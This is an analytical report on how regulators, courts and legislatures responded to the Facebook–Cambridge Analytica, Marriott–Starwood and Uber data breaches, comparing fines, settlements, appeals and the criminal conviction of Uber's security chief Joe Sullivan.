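The ICO fined Facebook £500,000 in October 2018, the maximum under the old British law and the same amount Equifax's subsidiary had been fined a month earlier. It found that Facebook had given developers access to people's data without clear enough consent and had failed to keep the data secure because it had not made suitable checks on the apps. By that reasoning, a company that gives outsiders access to data and never checks what they take has failed on security even if nobody hacks it. The GDPR would have allowed a fine of up to about $1.6 billion, or 4% of Facebook's 2017 revenue. Facebook appealed, then settled in October 2019 by paying the £500,000 without admitting liability.

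The SEC charged Facebook with misleading investors. Facebook had known since 2015 that Kogan had passed on user data, but for more than two years its filings described misuse by developers only as something that might happen. Facebook settled on 24 July 2019 for $100 million without admitting or denying the charge. That was more than 150 times the ICO's fine for the misuse itself.

On the same day, the FTC announced the $5 billion penalty, which it had the power to seek because of an older case. In 2011 the agency had accused Facebook of deceiving users about, among other things, how much data apps could access. Facebook paid nothing, but it accepted an order, final in 2012, that prohibited further misrepresentation and required a privacy programme with an outside assessment every two years. Breaking that order exposed Facebook to civil penalties of up to $42,530 per violation. Without the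 order, the FTC probably could not have sought such penalties over Cambridge Analytica.

*Statement of Chairman Joe Simons* (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019), issued by the FTC's Republican majority, set out how Facebook had violated the order. The company had again misled users about what apps could see and had let money influence how it enforced its rules on developers. Chopra cited internal documents under which apps that spent enough on Facebook advertising could collect excessive data, while smaller spenders lost access. The complaint also covered facial recognition and phone numbers that users had given for security but Facebook had used for advertising. The $5 billion penalty was therefore not for Cambridge Analytica alone.

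PricewaterhouseCoopers, the accounting firm Facebook had hired as its outside assessor, was reviewing the privacy programme while these violations went on. Its reviews evidently did not stop them, which is a reason for caution about any settlement that relies on assessors the company pays.

The majority calculated that the penalty equalled about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit. The GDPR's ceiling of 4% of revenue would have been about $2.2 billion, less than half as much. Chopra objected that this comparison ignored the number and duration of Facebook's violations, for which European regulators could have imposed far greater fines and banned some of its data processing. European practice since then supports the majority, as no GDPR fine has come close to $5 billion. Still, Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked, according to MIT Technology Review's *Forget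 the fine*.

The new order also changed how Facebook handles privacy decisions. A board committee of independent directors oversees privacy, and Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, must certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies. Zuckerberg could face civil and criminal penalties for a knowingly false certificate. Facebook must also tell the FTC within 30 days about any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users. The order took effect in April 2020, and Meta reported to the SEC that it paid the $5 billion that month.

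### The dissents over Zuckerberg

The commissioners approved the settlement three to two. Both Democrats, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, dissented, largely over how it treated individuals. Slaughter wanted the FTC to sue Facebook and Zuckerberg.

Chopra's argument started from the 2012 order. Such orders bind a company's officers and directors, even those they do not name, and courts have held officers liable for failing to take all reasonable steps to comply. The FTC had obtained penalties from individual officers in earlier cases. Zuckerberg controlled nearly 60% of the votes at Facebook, and the press had reported that in its early years as a public company nobody could ban an app without his personal approval. Chopra thought the public evidence already justified charging him, but the majority could not point to a deposition of Zuckerberg or any other officer or director, and the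 settlement released all of them from liability.

The release covered every violation of the 2012 order before 12 June 2019, including violations the FTC had not discovered. It also covered other consumer protection claims under Section 5, but only those the agency already knew about. Chopra found no earlier FTC order with a release this broad, and pointed out that the agency regularly charged the heads of small firms. On the day of the settlement, the FTC brought charges against Kogan and against Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive. Both settled without paying a fine.

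Simons and colleagues replied that naming Zuckerberg as a defendant was "optics over substance". The order limited his power over privacy and made him personally liable for false certificates, which they thought would benefit consumers more than a lawsuit over past conduct. They also argued that no court would have awarded as much. The largest consumer protection penalty a court had ever imposed in an FTC case was $168 million, against the satellite television company Dish Network, where the theoretical maximum was over $727 billion. A judge would not have redesigned Facebook's board either, since the FTC could not show that the existing board was illegal.

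The majority was more convincing than the dissent on money and governance, but its case for the release is weaker. It wrote that keeping the right to sue Zuckerberg over violations it "did not find" would not serve the public interest, and it stressed that staff had reviewed millions of pages. Chopra objected that the agency had not found such violations partly because it had not questioned the people who would know. The majority also described releases as bargaining chips, so Facebook presumably gave something in return for this one. Shareholders later argued in court that the company had paid extra to protect its chief executive.

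The FTC became more willing to name executives after the Democrats took control of it in 2021, as in its order against Drizly's chief executive. But Drizly was small compared with Facebook, which fits Chopra's point that the agency is more willing to name executives at small companies than at large ones.

### The Irish decisions

Cambridge Analytica obtained its data years before the GDPR applied, so the Irish DPC, Facebook's lead authority, could not fine Facebook for it under that law. The DPC's breach decisions concern later leaks.

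| Incident | Date of decision | GDPR articles infringed | Fine | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 breaches, June to December 2018 | March 2022 | 5, 24 | €17 million | Paid |
| Scraped profiles | November 2022 | 25 | €265 million | Under appeal |
| Readable passwords | September 2024 | 5, 32, 33 | €91 million | Under appeal |
| Stolen login tokens, September 2018 | December 2024 | 25, 33 | €251 million | Under appeal |

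The scraping case most resembles Cambridge Analytica. Bertuzzi reported in *Meta Sanctioned With €265m Over Data Scraping Practices* that Facebook data on 533 million people in 106 countries, about 86 million of them in the EU, appeared on a hacker forum in April 2021. The data included names, phone numbers, birth dates and locations. Outsiders had collected it with automated tools from features that Facebook offered to everyone, including one that found people's profiles from the phone numbers in a user's address book.

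The DPC treated this as a design failure. Article 25 requires a controller to build data protection into its products and to ensure that, by default, they process only the data needed for each purpose. Data Protection Commission (2022) found that Facebook had infringed both requirements between May 2018 and September 2019, fined it, and ordered it to fix its systems. The announcement contains no finding that Facebook should have reported a breach. Article 25 is a more natural basis for a fine than Article 32 when a company's features work as built but expose too much data, and it then matters little whether anybody was hacked.

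The login-token case was an ordinary intrusion. Three Facebook features, used together, produced a token, a coded credential that gave full access to another user's account. Between 14 and 28 September 2018, intruders used these tokens to enter about 29 million accounts, some 3 million of them in the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area. They could access contact details, religion, private posts and children's data. Facebook's security staff noticed an unusual rise in video uploads, fixed the flaw and reported the breach that month.

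Data Protection Commission (2024) broke the €251 million down by infringement:

- €130 million for failing to build data protection into the design
- €110 million for failing to limit by default the data it processed
- €8 million for leaving out of the breach notice information that Facebook could and should have included
- €3 million for failing to document the breaches properly

Nearly all of the fine was therefore for the design, and Facebook still received a penalty for an incomplete report despite reporting quickly. Both articles carry the GDPR's lower maximum fine, which for Meta was about $2.7 billion, roughly ten times what it was fined.

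In the password case, Facebook had stored some users' passwords in readable form on its internal systems, where its own employees could have found them. It told the DPC in March 2019. Although no outsider is known to have seen the passwords, Data Protection Commission (2024) found that the company had failed to notify a breach as Article 33 requires, had kept no proper record of it and had not secured the passwords. The fine is the smallest of the three large ones, even though it is the only one based partly on Article 5(1)(f), which carries the higher maximum. The case is also a useful precedent for data that a company exposes only to its own staff.

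The DPC decided the token case more than six years after the breach and the password case five and a half years after Facebook's report. Almost all the delay came before the DPC had a draft decision to share with other countries' regulators. It sent them the password draft in June 2024 and the token draft in September 2024, and each case ended within about three months. No regulator objected to either draft, though such objections are often blamed for slow GDPR cases.

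### What Meta has paid

Of these four fines, Meta has paid only the €17 million. IAPP's *Irish DPC fines Meta 17M euros over 2018 data breaches* reported that two foreign regulators objected to the draft decision on that fine before the authorities reached consensus. The other three, totaling €607 million, are still in the Irish courts. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, a fine becomes payable under Irish law only when a court confirms it, and an appeal suspends collection.

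Meta has good reason to appeal, and it has done so repeatedly. In October 2025 it had nine appeals pending against the regulator, according to the High Court's judgment in *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd v Data Protection Commissioner* (2025). In the scraping case, the company also argues that Ireland's constitution does not allow a non-court body to impose such large penalties. If that argument succeeded, it would threaten the regulator's other large fines too.

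Meta also asked the High Court to pause the scraping case until the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on a separate fine against WhatsApp. A judge agreed in 2024, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in March 2025, holding that more delay was "clearly inimical" to deciding the case efficiently (The Irish Times, *Meta challenge over €265m fines must go ahead, Court of Appeal rules*, 2025). In February 2026 the EU court backed WhatsApp's right to challenge the European Data Protection Board's part in raising its fine to €225 million (Business Recorder, *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine*, 2026). The ruling has limited bearing on the Facebook breach decisions, since the other regulators accepted all three large fines without a vote of the Board.

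Meta does seem to expect to pay something. The Irish Times' *Meta's Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines* (2026) reported the provision in November. The €4 billion is more than the roughly €2.8 billion in DPC fines that Meta's companies had under appeal in April, most of which are not for breaches.

### Zuckerberg before three legislatures

The political response was much faster than the fines. Zuckerberg testified before two Senate committees on 10 April 2018, less than a month after the story broke, and before a House committee the next day. Dozens of members had four or five minutes each, which left little room for follow-up questions. On 22 May, three days before the GDPR began to apply, he met the leaders of the European Parliament's political groups in Brussels. They asked all their questions first and he answered selectively at the end, which drew loud complaints.

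Zuckerberg refused repeated requests to appear before the British House of Commons committee investigating disinformation. Facebook sent its chief technology officer instead, and the committee complained that many questions remained unanswered. In November 2018 it invited legislators from eight other countries to a joint hearing in London, where Zuckerberg's name was placed in front of an empty chair. A British committee cannot compel a witness who stays abroad, so he faced no legal penalty for refusing.

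The committee forced Ted Kramer, an American app developer who was suing Facebook, to hand over internal Facebook documents while he was in London. The documents had emerged in the lawsuit, and the committee published a selection in December 2018. Chopra cited them the following July as evidence that Zuckerberg had discussed how to get more revenue and data out of app developers.

The only major US law to come out of the affair was the California Consumer Privacy Act. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had been collecting signatures to put a privacy law to a popular vote. Facebook had given money to the opposing campaign but withdrew that support in April 2018. The legislature passed the act on 28 June, the last day Mactaggart could withdraw his proposal. The act's opening findings mention Cambridge Analytica.

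The law lets Californians see and delete the data companies hold on them and stop its sale. It also gives them a right to fixed damages, but friends of Kogan's quiz takers would have struggled to use it. That right mostly doesn't cover profile data such as likes and birthdays, and Facebook had authorised the access.

### Users, states and shareholders in court

American users brought a class action against Facebook, which argued that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they share with friends on social media. In 2019 federal judge Vince Chhabria rejected that view and allowed most of the case to proceed, accepting that the loss of privacy was itself an injury. In December 2022 Meta agreed to pay $725 million without admitting wrongdoing. Anyone in the United States who had used Facebook between May 2007 and December 2022 could claim. Payments started in 2025, after appeals,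 and averaged about $30. That is more than most claimants would have received from Equifax's cash alternative under its original cap, although the Facebook data is much less useful to a thief.

The states did less than they had over Equifax. The District of Columbia sued in 2018, lost in the trial court in June 2023, and appealed. California settled its consumer protection lawsuit in December 2025, and a court approved the deal in March 2026.

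Only shareholders brought the directors to trial. They used a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Such suits are difficult in Delaware, where Meta was incorporated, because directors are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith, for instance by setting up no system to monitor compliance or by knowingly ignoring warnings. The 2012 order helped the shareholders because it was a formal warning that identified the problem and the steps the company had to take.

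The plaintiffs, who included pension funds, wanted Zuckerberg, former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg and several other current and former directors to repay Meta about $8 billion for the FTC penalty, other settlements and legal fees. They alleged that the directors had let Facebook violate the order and had then agreed to an inflated FTC penalty to keep Zuckerberg from being named. The defendants denied this. The trial opened on 16 July 2025, but the parties settled the next day, before Zuckerberg or Sandberg had testified. The settlement was for $190 million, according to terms disclosed that November.

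That is about 2% of what the plaintiffs had asked for. Because the case settled, no court has yet answered the main factual question, which is what Zuckerberg knew about Facebook's compliance with the 2012 order. The suit did show that a release from the FTC does not protect directors from their own shareholders. This route depends on the company first losing a lot of money, so it works best after a large regulatory penalty and hardly at all after one as small as the ICO's.

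## The Marriott breach: one leak judged in Britain and in the United States

When the American hotel group Marriott International bought Starwood in September 2016, an intruder had already been inside Starwood's reservation system for two years. Marriott did not notice until 2018. British and American authorities judged the intrusion separately, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Britain's ICO, acting as lead authority for the EU, fined Marriott £18.4 million in October 2020. The American cases ended in 2024 with a $52 million payment to the states and an FTC order that imposed 20 years of duties but no fine.

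### Four years in the reservation system

The intruder entered Starwood's network on 29 July 2014, according to the timeline in Clifford Chance's *UK Information Commissioner Imposes Second Significantly Reduced GDPR Penalty* (2020), then collected login details and exported data from the reservation database. After Marriott took over Starwood, it kept the two networks separate. It planned to move Starwood's data to its own network before the GDPR took effect in May 2018 and then shut down the old systems, but the move slipped to the end of that year, as Stephenson Harwood's *An analysis of the Monetary Penalty Notice* (2020) explains.

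On 7 September 2018 the intruder set off an alert on database tables that held payment card details. Accenture, the contractor that managed the database, told Marriott the next day. On 19 November Marriott's investigators decrypted two files that the intruder had deleted and found personal data in them. Marriott told the ICO on 22 November and the public on 30 November.

Marriott first estimated that the breach affected about 500 million guests, a figure Business Traveller (2019) repeated the following summer. The company later settled on 339 million guest records. Some guests had several records, so the number of people affected is unknown. About 30.1 million records came from the European Economic Area, including 7 million from Britain. The American attorneys general counted about 131.5 million guests in the United States. The data included names, contact details, travel dates and, in 5.25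 million cases, unencrypted passport numbers.

### How £99 million became £18.4 million

Before fining a company, the ICO must send it a notice of intent with a proposed sum, which the company can contest. Marriott received its notice on 5 July 2019 and disclosed it to American investors. Four days after the notice, the ICO confirmed the sum of £99,200,396 in *Intention to fine Marriott International, Inc more than £99 million under GDPR* (2019). The ICO then had six months to impose a penalty, but the two sides agreed to extend the deadline several times. Marriott made three rounds of written arguments, although the law entitled it to only one.

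The ICO had calculated the £99.2 million with an unpublished internal procedure that set fines mainly by turnover. Marriott and British Airways, which was also facing a fine, argued that this was unlawful, according to Macfarlanes' *Lessons from the ICO's decisions*. This was Marriott's most valuable argument, and in December 2019 the ICO told both companies that it would drop the procedure.

The ICO recalculated the fine using the five steps in its published policy: remove any profit from the breach, add a sum for its seriousness, add more for aggravating factors, add more to deter others, and subtract for mitigating factors. Marriott had made no profit, and the ICO added nothing for aggravating factors or deterrence. Before any reduction for mitigating factors, the fine was therefore the £28 million the ICO set for seriousness, citing the huge number of people affected and Marriott's negligence.

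| Stage | Marriott | British Airways |
|---|---|---|
| Intended fine, July 2019 | £99.2 million | £183.4 million |
| New figure for seriousness | £28 million | £30 million |
| After 20% off for mitigation | £22.4 million | £24 million |
| After the pandemic reduction | £18.4 million | £20 million |

The ICO cut Marriott's proposed fine by £80.8 million, and £71.2 million of that (88%) came off before it applied any discount. Orrick's *Marriott Secures 80% Reduction in ICO Fine, but Here's What You Missed* (2020) complained that the decision did not explain this drop in detail. The change of method probably accounts for most of it, but the ICO also dropped three accusations without stating how much any of them had added to the proposed fine.

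The first was that Marriott had reported the breach too late. The ICO accepted that the company knew of an incident in September but learned only on 19 November that personal data was involved, so its report three days later met the 72-hour deadline. The ICO rejected Marriott's view that a controller must be "reasonably certain" of a breach before reporting it, saying it is enough that the controller can conclude a breach is likely. The finding on timing was still generous to Marriott, which reported the breach 75 days after it heard of the alert. Any company that investigated slowly would get the same extra time unless the regulator were willing to decide that it should have known sooner.

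The ICO also withdrew the charge that Marriott had not properly told its guests, because Marriott had emailed those whose addresses it held. A website and press release alone would not have been enough. The ICO dropped its criticism of gaps in multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, because Marriott had relied on two outside assessors' reports that wrongly described the protection as complete.

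The ICO gave the 20% discount partly because Marriott had increased its security budget before it knew of the breach, acted quickly to limit the damage and cooperated with the investigation. It also counted the press coverage, which had alerted other companies to the danger, and the harm to Marriott's reputation. Those last two grounds would apply to almost any large breach, so part of the discount is close to automatic. The ICO took off the final £4 million because of the pandemic's effect on Marriott's finances.

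British Airways had a much smaller breach, but its case followed the same course. In the summer of 2018 an attacker altered the airline's website so that it copied customers' card details to another site, and may have accessed the data of about 429,600 people. The airline reported the breach a day after learning of it. In its *Penalty Notice* (2020), the ICO concluded that the fine would cause no financial hardship, but still took off £4 million because its pandemic guidance had said that fines were likely to fall. It also denied that the original £183.4 million had influenced the new calculation. Marriott's breach involved almost 800 times as many records, yet the ICO's figure for its seriousness was slightly lower. The kind of data evidently mattered much more than the number of victims, since the airline had lost card numbers together with their security codes.

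The ICO told both companies that turnover remained a legitimate factor, and in October 2020 it published draft guidance that made turnover the starting point for fines. Stephenson Harwood calculated that this guidance would have produced a starting figure for Marriott of more than double the £99.2 million. The same facts could thus lead to £28 million or about £200 million, depending on the method. Marriott paid just over 0.1% of its worldwide turnover, although the GDPR allowed fines of up to 4%.

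### Why only four months counted

The intrusion lasted about 50 months, but the ICO penalised Marriott only for the period from 25 May to 17 September 2018, because the GDPR does not apply to conduct before it took effect. The ICO made no finding about the 20 months between the takeover and 25 May 2018.

Although the ICO was judging less than four months of Marriott's security, it could consider all 339 million records. It reasoned that the intruder could still move freely through the database after 25 May, so people whose records he had reached earlier continued to be affected.

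The date also determined how much the ICO could fine Marriott. Its fine was 37 times that of Equifax's British subsidiary, which had received the maximum under the old law, because the intruder was still in Marriott's systems when the new law took effect. If Marriott had retired Starwood's systems on schedule, the old maximum might well have applied to it too.

### Buying a company and its breach

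In July 2019 the ICO blamed Marriott for failing to examine Starwood properly when it bought the company. In its final decision, the ICO accepted that a buyer may be unable to inspect a competitor's systems in depth during a takeover, and did not decide whether Marriott could have done so. But it found that checking those systems was not "a 'one-off' requirement", and that once Marriott ran them, it had a continuing duty to make them secure, whatever it had been able to see before the purchase.

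The ICO found four failures after May 2018:

- Marriott did not adequately monitor accounts with special privileges.
- Its monitoring of the databases was inadequate, with alerts only on tables that held card data.
- It had not restricted what could run on critical servers.
- It encrypted some passport numbers but not others, and could not explain why.

Marriott argued that it had followed the card industry's security standard, that Accenture had managed parts of the system, and that the old network was due to close. None of these arguments reduced Marriott's responsibility. The ruling on the card standard matters most in practice, because companies often give card numbers their strongest protection, as banks require, and neglect passport numbers, which are harder to replace.

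Stephenson Harwood advises buyers to obtain warranties and indemnities from the seller, which works when a parent company sells a subsidiary. But Starwood was a listed company, and its many shareholders had already been paid, so Marriott had no obvious party from whom to recover its costs.

American regulators took a similar position for different reasons. The FTC alleged that Starwood had suffered an earlier theft of card data, which Starwood disclosed in November 2015, days after Marriott announced the purchase. According to the FTC's complaint, as quoted by Perkins Coie, Marriott "reviewed and evaluated" Starwood's security before completing the deal, including the failures behind that theft. On this account, Marriott knew that Starwood's defences were poor and still missed a second intruder. This is a stronger accusation than the ICO's, which did not depend on what Marriott knew in 2016.

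### The American settlements of 2024

The FTC and the states announced parallel settlements on 9 October 2024. *FTC Takes Action Against Marriott and Starwood Over Multiple Data Breaches* (Dissent, 2024) reproduces the FTC's statement, which covered three breaches between 2014 and 2020. The third began in September 2018, the month Marriott discovered the intrusion at Starwood. According to CPO Magazine, someone used a stolen employee login to enter Marriott's own network several times until February 2020 and reached 5.2 million guest records, apparently looking for loyalty points.

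The FTC could consider all six years because its power over unfair and deceptive practices long predates the breaches. It also named Starwood in the case, so it could address conduct from before the takeover. Its criticisms partly overlapped with the ICO's, especially on monitoring, but it also faulted the companies' multi-factor authentication, which the ICO had excused.

| | ICO | FTC | States |
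|---|---|---|---|
| Period or events judged | May to September 2018 | Three breaches, 2014 to 2020 | Starwood database breach |
| Time since Marriott's first report | 23 months | Almost six years | Almost six years |
| Payment | £18.4 million | None | $52 million |
| Continuing duties | None beyond the GDPR | 20 years under an FTC order | Security programme with outside assessments |

The FTC imposed no fine, as is usual for a first violation. The $52 million came from a separate agreement with 49 states and the District of Columbia, according to Perkins Coie's *FTC and State Coalition Settle Data Breach Cases with Marriott*. California did not take part. Law360's *Marriott Inks $52M Deal with States Over Guest Data Breach* (2024) reports that the states relied on their consumer protection, data security and breach notification laws. Pennsylvania's share was $1,685,515 (Pennsylvania Attorney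 General, *Attorney General Henry Joins $52 Million Multistate Settlement with Marriott*, 2024).

The FTC's order, which became final that December, requires a security programme with independent assessments. Marriott must certify its compliance every year for 20 years, as Cyber Daily reported, and may keep personal data only as long as it reasonably needs it. The states' agreement also requires Marriott to assess the security of any company it buys and plan how to fix any weaknesses, a requirement the ICO's penalty did not include.

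Neither system was clearly harsher. The British fine was worth about $24 million, less than half the states' total, but it came to about 61 pence per European record, compared with about 40 cents per American guest. The ICO was also four years faster. However, it left Marriott with no new obligations, while the American orders will still bind the company after most of the managers who agreed to them have left. Marriott admitted no liability in either country.

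### What guests received

None of the money went to guests. The British fine went to the Treasury, according to Wired-GOV's *ICO fines Marriott International Inc £18.4million* (2020), which reproduced the ICO's announcement. Other EU regulators had approved the decision, and about three-quarters of the European records belonged to people outside Britain, but those regulators' countries received nothing. The $52 million went to the American states.

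Marriott provided a call centre and free monitoring of the web for guests' stolen details. It said it had spent more than $50 million on such help, but the ICO gave it no credit for this. Marriott offered to pay for a new passport only if a guest had suffered fraud. Under the FTC settlement, American customers can ask Marriott to delete their data and restore stolen loyalty points.

Private claims have done little better. Martin Bryant, a British journalist, sued in 2020 on behalf of guests in England and Wales. Bird & Bird, in *Information Commissioner fines Marriott International Inc. £18.4 million*, expected the ICO's findings to help claimants. But in 2021 the UK Supreme Court held in *Lloyd v Google*, a case under the earlier data protection law, that such a claim could not win damages for a whole group without evidence of what each person had suffered. In the United States, a federal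 appeals court ruled in June 2025 that members of Starwood's loyalty programme had agreed in its terms not to sue as a class. They can still sue individually, but few would do so over a hotel booking.

### The attribution to China

Hotel records would interest an intelligence service because they show where officials and their contacts have travelled. In December 2018 the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, publicly blamed China for the intrusion. Attorney General William Barr repeated the accusation in February 2020 while announcing charges against four Chinese officers over the Equifax breach. Prosecutors have announced no charges over Marriott. In October 2020 the ICO still described the attack as coming from "an unknown source".

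Attributing the attack to China did not help Marriott. The ICO held that the sophistication of an attack was irrelevant because the penalty was for the company's own security failures. Marriott's chief executive, Arne Sorenson, was questioned by the US Senate in March 2019, at the same hearing as the new head of Equifax, but nobody in China has appeared in court over the breach.

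## Uber's concealed breach and the conviction of its security chief

Uber, the ride-hailing company, hid a data breach for more than a year, whereas Marriott reported its breach three days after finding personal data in the intruder's files. In late 2016 two hackers copied data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers around the world, and the company paid them $100,000 to delete it and keep quiet. American and European authorities later penalised Uber, and a jury convicted its security chief, Joe Sullivan, of two crimes for his part in the cover-up.

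### A second theft in the middle of an investigation

In 2014, before the breach that Uber concealed, an intruder found a key to the company's cloud storage in code that an Uber engineer had posted publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and used it to take data on more than 100,000 people. The FTC began investigating Uber's security and the company's promises about it. In 2015 it formally asked Uber whether anyone else had gained unauthorised access to users' data.

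Uber hired Sullivan that year. He had prosecuted computer crime for the US government and then run security at Facebook. According to the appeal court's opinion, *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), he briefed FTC staff on Uber's security, testified about its use of encryption and supervised at least two of its official statements to the agency. He also became Uber's deputy general counsel in August 2016.

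The second theft, that autumn, closely resembled the first. The FTC found that Uber let engineers access its private GitHub pages through personal accounts, without requiring a second proof of identity. The hackers said they got in with passwords that had leaked from other companies. They found another storage key in plain text and used it to download unencrypted files. The US data alone included 25.6 million names with email addresses, 22.1 million names with mobile numbers, and the names and driving licence numbers of about 607,000 people.

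On 14 November 2016, ten days after Sullivan's testimony, one of the hackers emailed Uber and demanded a six-figure sum. Sullivan told colleagues "we can't let this get out", according to the government's final submission in the case, *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Duva and Laing, 2026).

Uber paid the hackers through its bug bounty programme, which many companies use to reward researchers who find a flaw and report it responsibly. These hackers had instead taken the data and asked for money, but Uber had them sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the hack as research and omitted that they had downloaded anything. They first signed under pseudonyms, then again in their real names after Uber worked out who they were. Uber therefore knew whom to report to the police but did not report them. By then the two had also stolen data from Lynda.com, a training site owned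 by LinkedIn.

Sullivan told Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, that the hackers had signed the nondisclosure agreements. He did not tell the general counsel about the breach, though he told other employees that he had. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber encrypted the data in its cloud storage, although the theft had shown that some of it was unencrypted. In August 2017 the FTC announced a settlement over the first breach without knowing about the second.

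That autumn Uber appointed a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that the hackers had downloaded no data, and left out how much Uber had paid. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and made the breach public on 21 November 2017.

### Five authorities, five penalties

| Announced | Authority | Main ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
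| April 2018 | FTC | Deceptive promises about privacy and security | Stricter order, no fine |
| September 2018 | 50 states and the District of Columbia | Failure to notify drivers | $148 million |
| November 2018 | British ICO | Poor security | £385,000 |
| November 2018 | Dutch data protection authority | Failure to report within 72 hours | €600,000 |
| December 2018 | French CNIL | Poor security | €400,000 |

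The FTC withdrew its 2017 settlement with Uber, which was not yet final, and negotiated a tougher one. Uber had misled the agency during an investigation but paid it nothing, because it was not under an FTC order at the time. Facebook's $5 billion penalty a year later depended on such an order. The new terms, which became final in October 2018, require Uber to tell the FTC whenever it has to report unauthorised access to consumers' data to any other American authority. Uber must also keep records of its bug bounty reports and send the agency every outside audit of its privacy programme, whereas the first version required only the initial audit. The FTC can seek up to $41,484 for each future violation. The World Privacy Forum, a campaign group, had wanted the settlement to go further and require audits against clear benchmarks, with the results made public, according to its *FTC announces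 expanded settlement with Uber, WPF comments included*.

The states had a simpler case. ITPro's *ICO fines Uber £385,000 following its 2016 data breach* describes their $148 million settlement as a penalty for failing to notify drivers. Most state laws cover driving licence numbers but not email addresses, so the roughly 600,000 drivers mattered more to the case than the millions of riders. The settlement came to nearly $250 per driver, and some states, including Pennsylvania, gave each of their affected drivers $100.

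In Europe, the Dutch authority led a task force on the breach. Its members came from Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Britain, according to the Dutch magazine Computable. The members investigated together, but each country then applied its own law to its own residents. Debevoise's *Uber Fined over $1.1Million by EU Data Protection Authorities* (2018) compares the first two decisions, in which the British fined Uber for failing to protect the data and the Dutch fined it for failing to report the breach.

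The difference came from national law. Since 2016 the Netherlands had required companies to report breaches within 72 hours, and Uber was a year late. In Britain, the ICO acknowledged there had been "no legal duty to report data breaches" under the old legislation, so it could not fine Uber for its silence. But it said the silence had probably added to the distress of the 2.7 million customers and almost 82,000 drivers affected there. It also objected to the payment. According to Out-Law's *Uber fined in the UK and Netherlands over data breach*, the ICO accepts that companies may pay ethical hackers who point out weaknesses, but not attackers who exploit them to steal personal data.

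The same Uber company could be fined in two countries. The ICO addressed its penalty to five Uber companies, which are listed in Stevens & Bolton's *Uber fined for data protection breach*. One was the Dutch Uber BV, which the Dutch authority had also fined. Uber argued in France that an establishment in another member state was responsible for the data, but the CNIL fined Uber France anyway, according to the law firm Hunton. The CNIL also refused to let Uber rely on a lack of reported harm, because the hackers might still use the data.

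Lawyers called the French fine a record for the CNIL, which broke it a month later by fining Google €50 million under the GDPR. Italy's regulator said at the time that it would act too, according to Global Data Review's *French and Italian watchdogs sanction Uber over 2016 hack* (2019). In 2022 the Italian regulator fined two Uber companies €4.24 million in total, mostly for other privacy failings it found while following up the breach.

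The three European fines of 2018 totalled about $1.6 million, roughly a ninetieth of what the American states obtained. Under the GDPR, the maximum fine for late notification alone would have been about $160 million, or 2% of Uber's 2017 revenue, and the Dutch authority would have led a single case for the whole EU. It has since led three such cases about Uber's drivers, none involving a breach. The two largest fines were €290 million in 2024 for sending drivers' data to the United States (EDPB, *Dutch SA imposes a fine of 290 million euro on Uber*) and almost €825 million in 2026 over automated decisions about drivers (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026).

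### The two crimes

Federal prosecutors charged Sullivan in August 2020. A grand jury later added three counts of wire fraud, but prosecutors dropped them before the trial, leaving two offences.

Obstruction of an agency proceeding carries up to five years in prison. The prosecution had to prove that a proceeding was pending before a federal agency, that Sullivan knew about it, and that he intentionally and corruptly tried to influence, obstruct or impede it. "Corruptly" means with an improper purpose, which can include withholding information.

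The FTC inquiry was therefore essential to this charge. In 2016 no general federal law required a company like Uber to report a breach, so without the inquiry its silence would mainly have been a matter for the states. Uber accepted that it had a duty to give the FTC this information, and Sullivan knew what the agency was looking for because he had just testified about it. His colleagues noted at the time that the news would "play very badly" given what Uber had already told the FTC.

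Misprision of a felony, the second offence, carries up to three years in prison. A person commits it by knowing of someone else's felony, failing to report it to the authorities and taking some active step to conceal it. Here the felony was the hackers' unauthorised access to Uber's storage, a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One of the hackers, Vasile Mereacre, pleaded guilty in 2019.

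Sullivan's main defence to misprision was that the agreement had authorised the hackers' access after the event, or that he had reasonably believed so. The appeal court rejected both arguments. Under the statute, authorisation is judged at the time of access, and nobody claimed that Uber had given permission in advance. On Sullivan's belief, McKeown pointed out that an agreement meant to excuse the hack would have described it accurately. A year later Sullivan was still calling the hackers "unauthorized" in an email to Khosrowshahi. He had also once signed a plea agreement in a hacking case that gave the maximum sentence as five years, which made it hard to claim he didn't know the hack was a felony.

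### The verdict, the sentence and the appeals

The jury convicted Sullivan on both counts in October 2022. He faced up to eight years in prison, and prosecutors asked for 15 months. In May 2023 Judge William Orrick sentenced him to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine.

The judge did not want people to read the sentence as an excuse. He said that anyone who thought the case was about judgement calls had misunderstood it, and that the next defendant in a similar case would go to prison "even if the defendant had the character of Pope Francis".

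A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the conviction in March 2025. Sullivan mainly argued that the trial judge should have told the jury to look for a link, or "nexus", between his conduct and the FTC proceeding. The government conceded on appeal that the law requires this link, but the panel held that the ordinary instructions already implied it, since there was only one proceeding and no one disputed that Sullivan knew about it.

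In November 2025 the panel issued a slightly amended opinion, and the appeal court declined to rehear the case. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear it. Its *Order List* (2026) gives no reasons, so the refusal leaves the conviction in place without endorsing the appeal court's reasoning.

### Was he the right person to prosecute?

Kalanick knew about the payment, and messages that prosecutors quoted in 2020 show him supporting the bug bounty plan early on, as long as staff documented it carefully. Prosecutors never charged him. They gave immunity to Craig Clark, the Uber lawyer who had worked on the agreement, in return for his testimony. In July 2022 they also agreed not to prosecute Uber, which admitted that its staff had hidden the breach from the FTC and promised to help with the case against Sullivan. To many people in the security industry, it looked as if Sullivan alone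 was being punished for a company decision.

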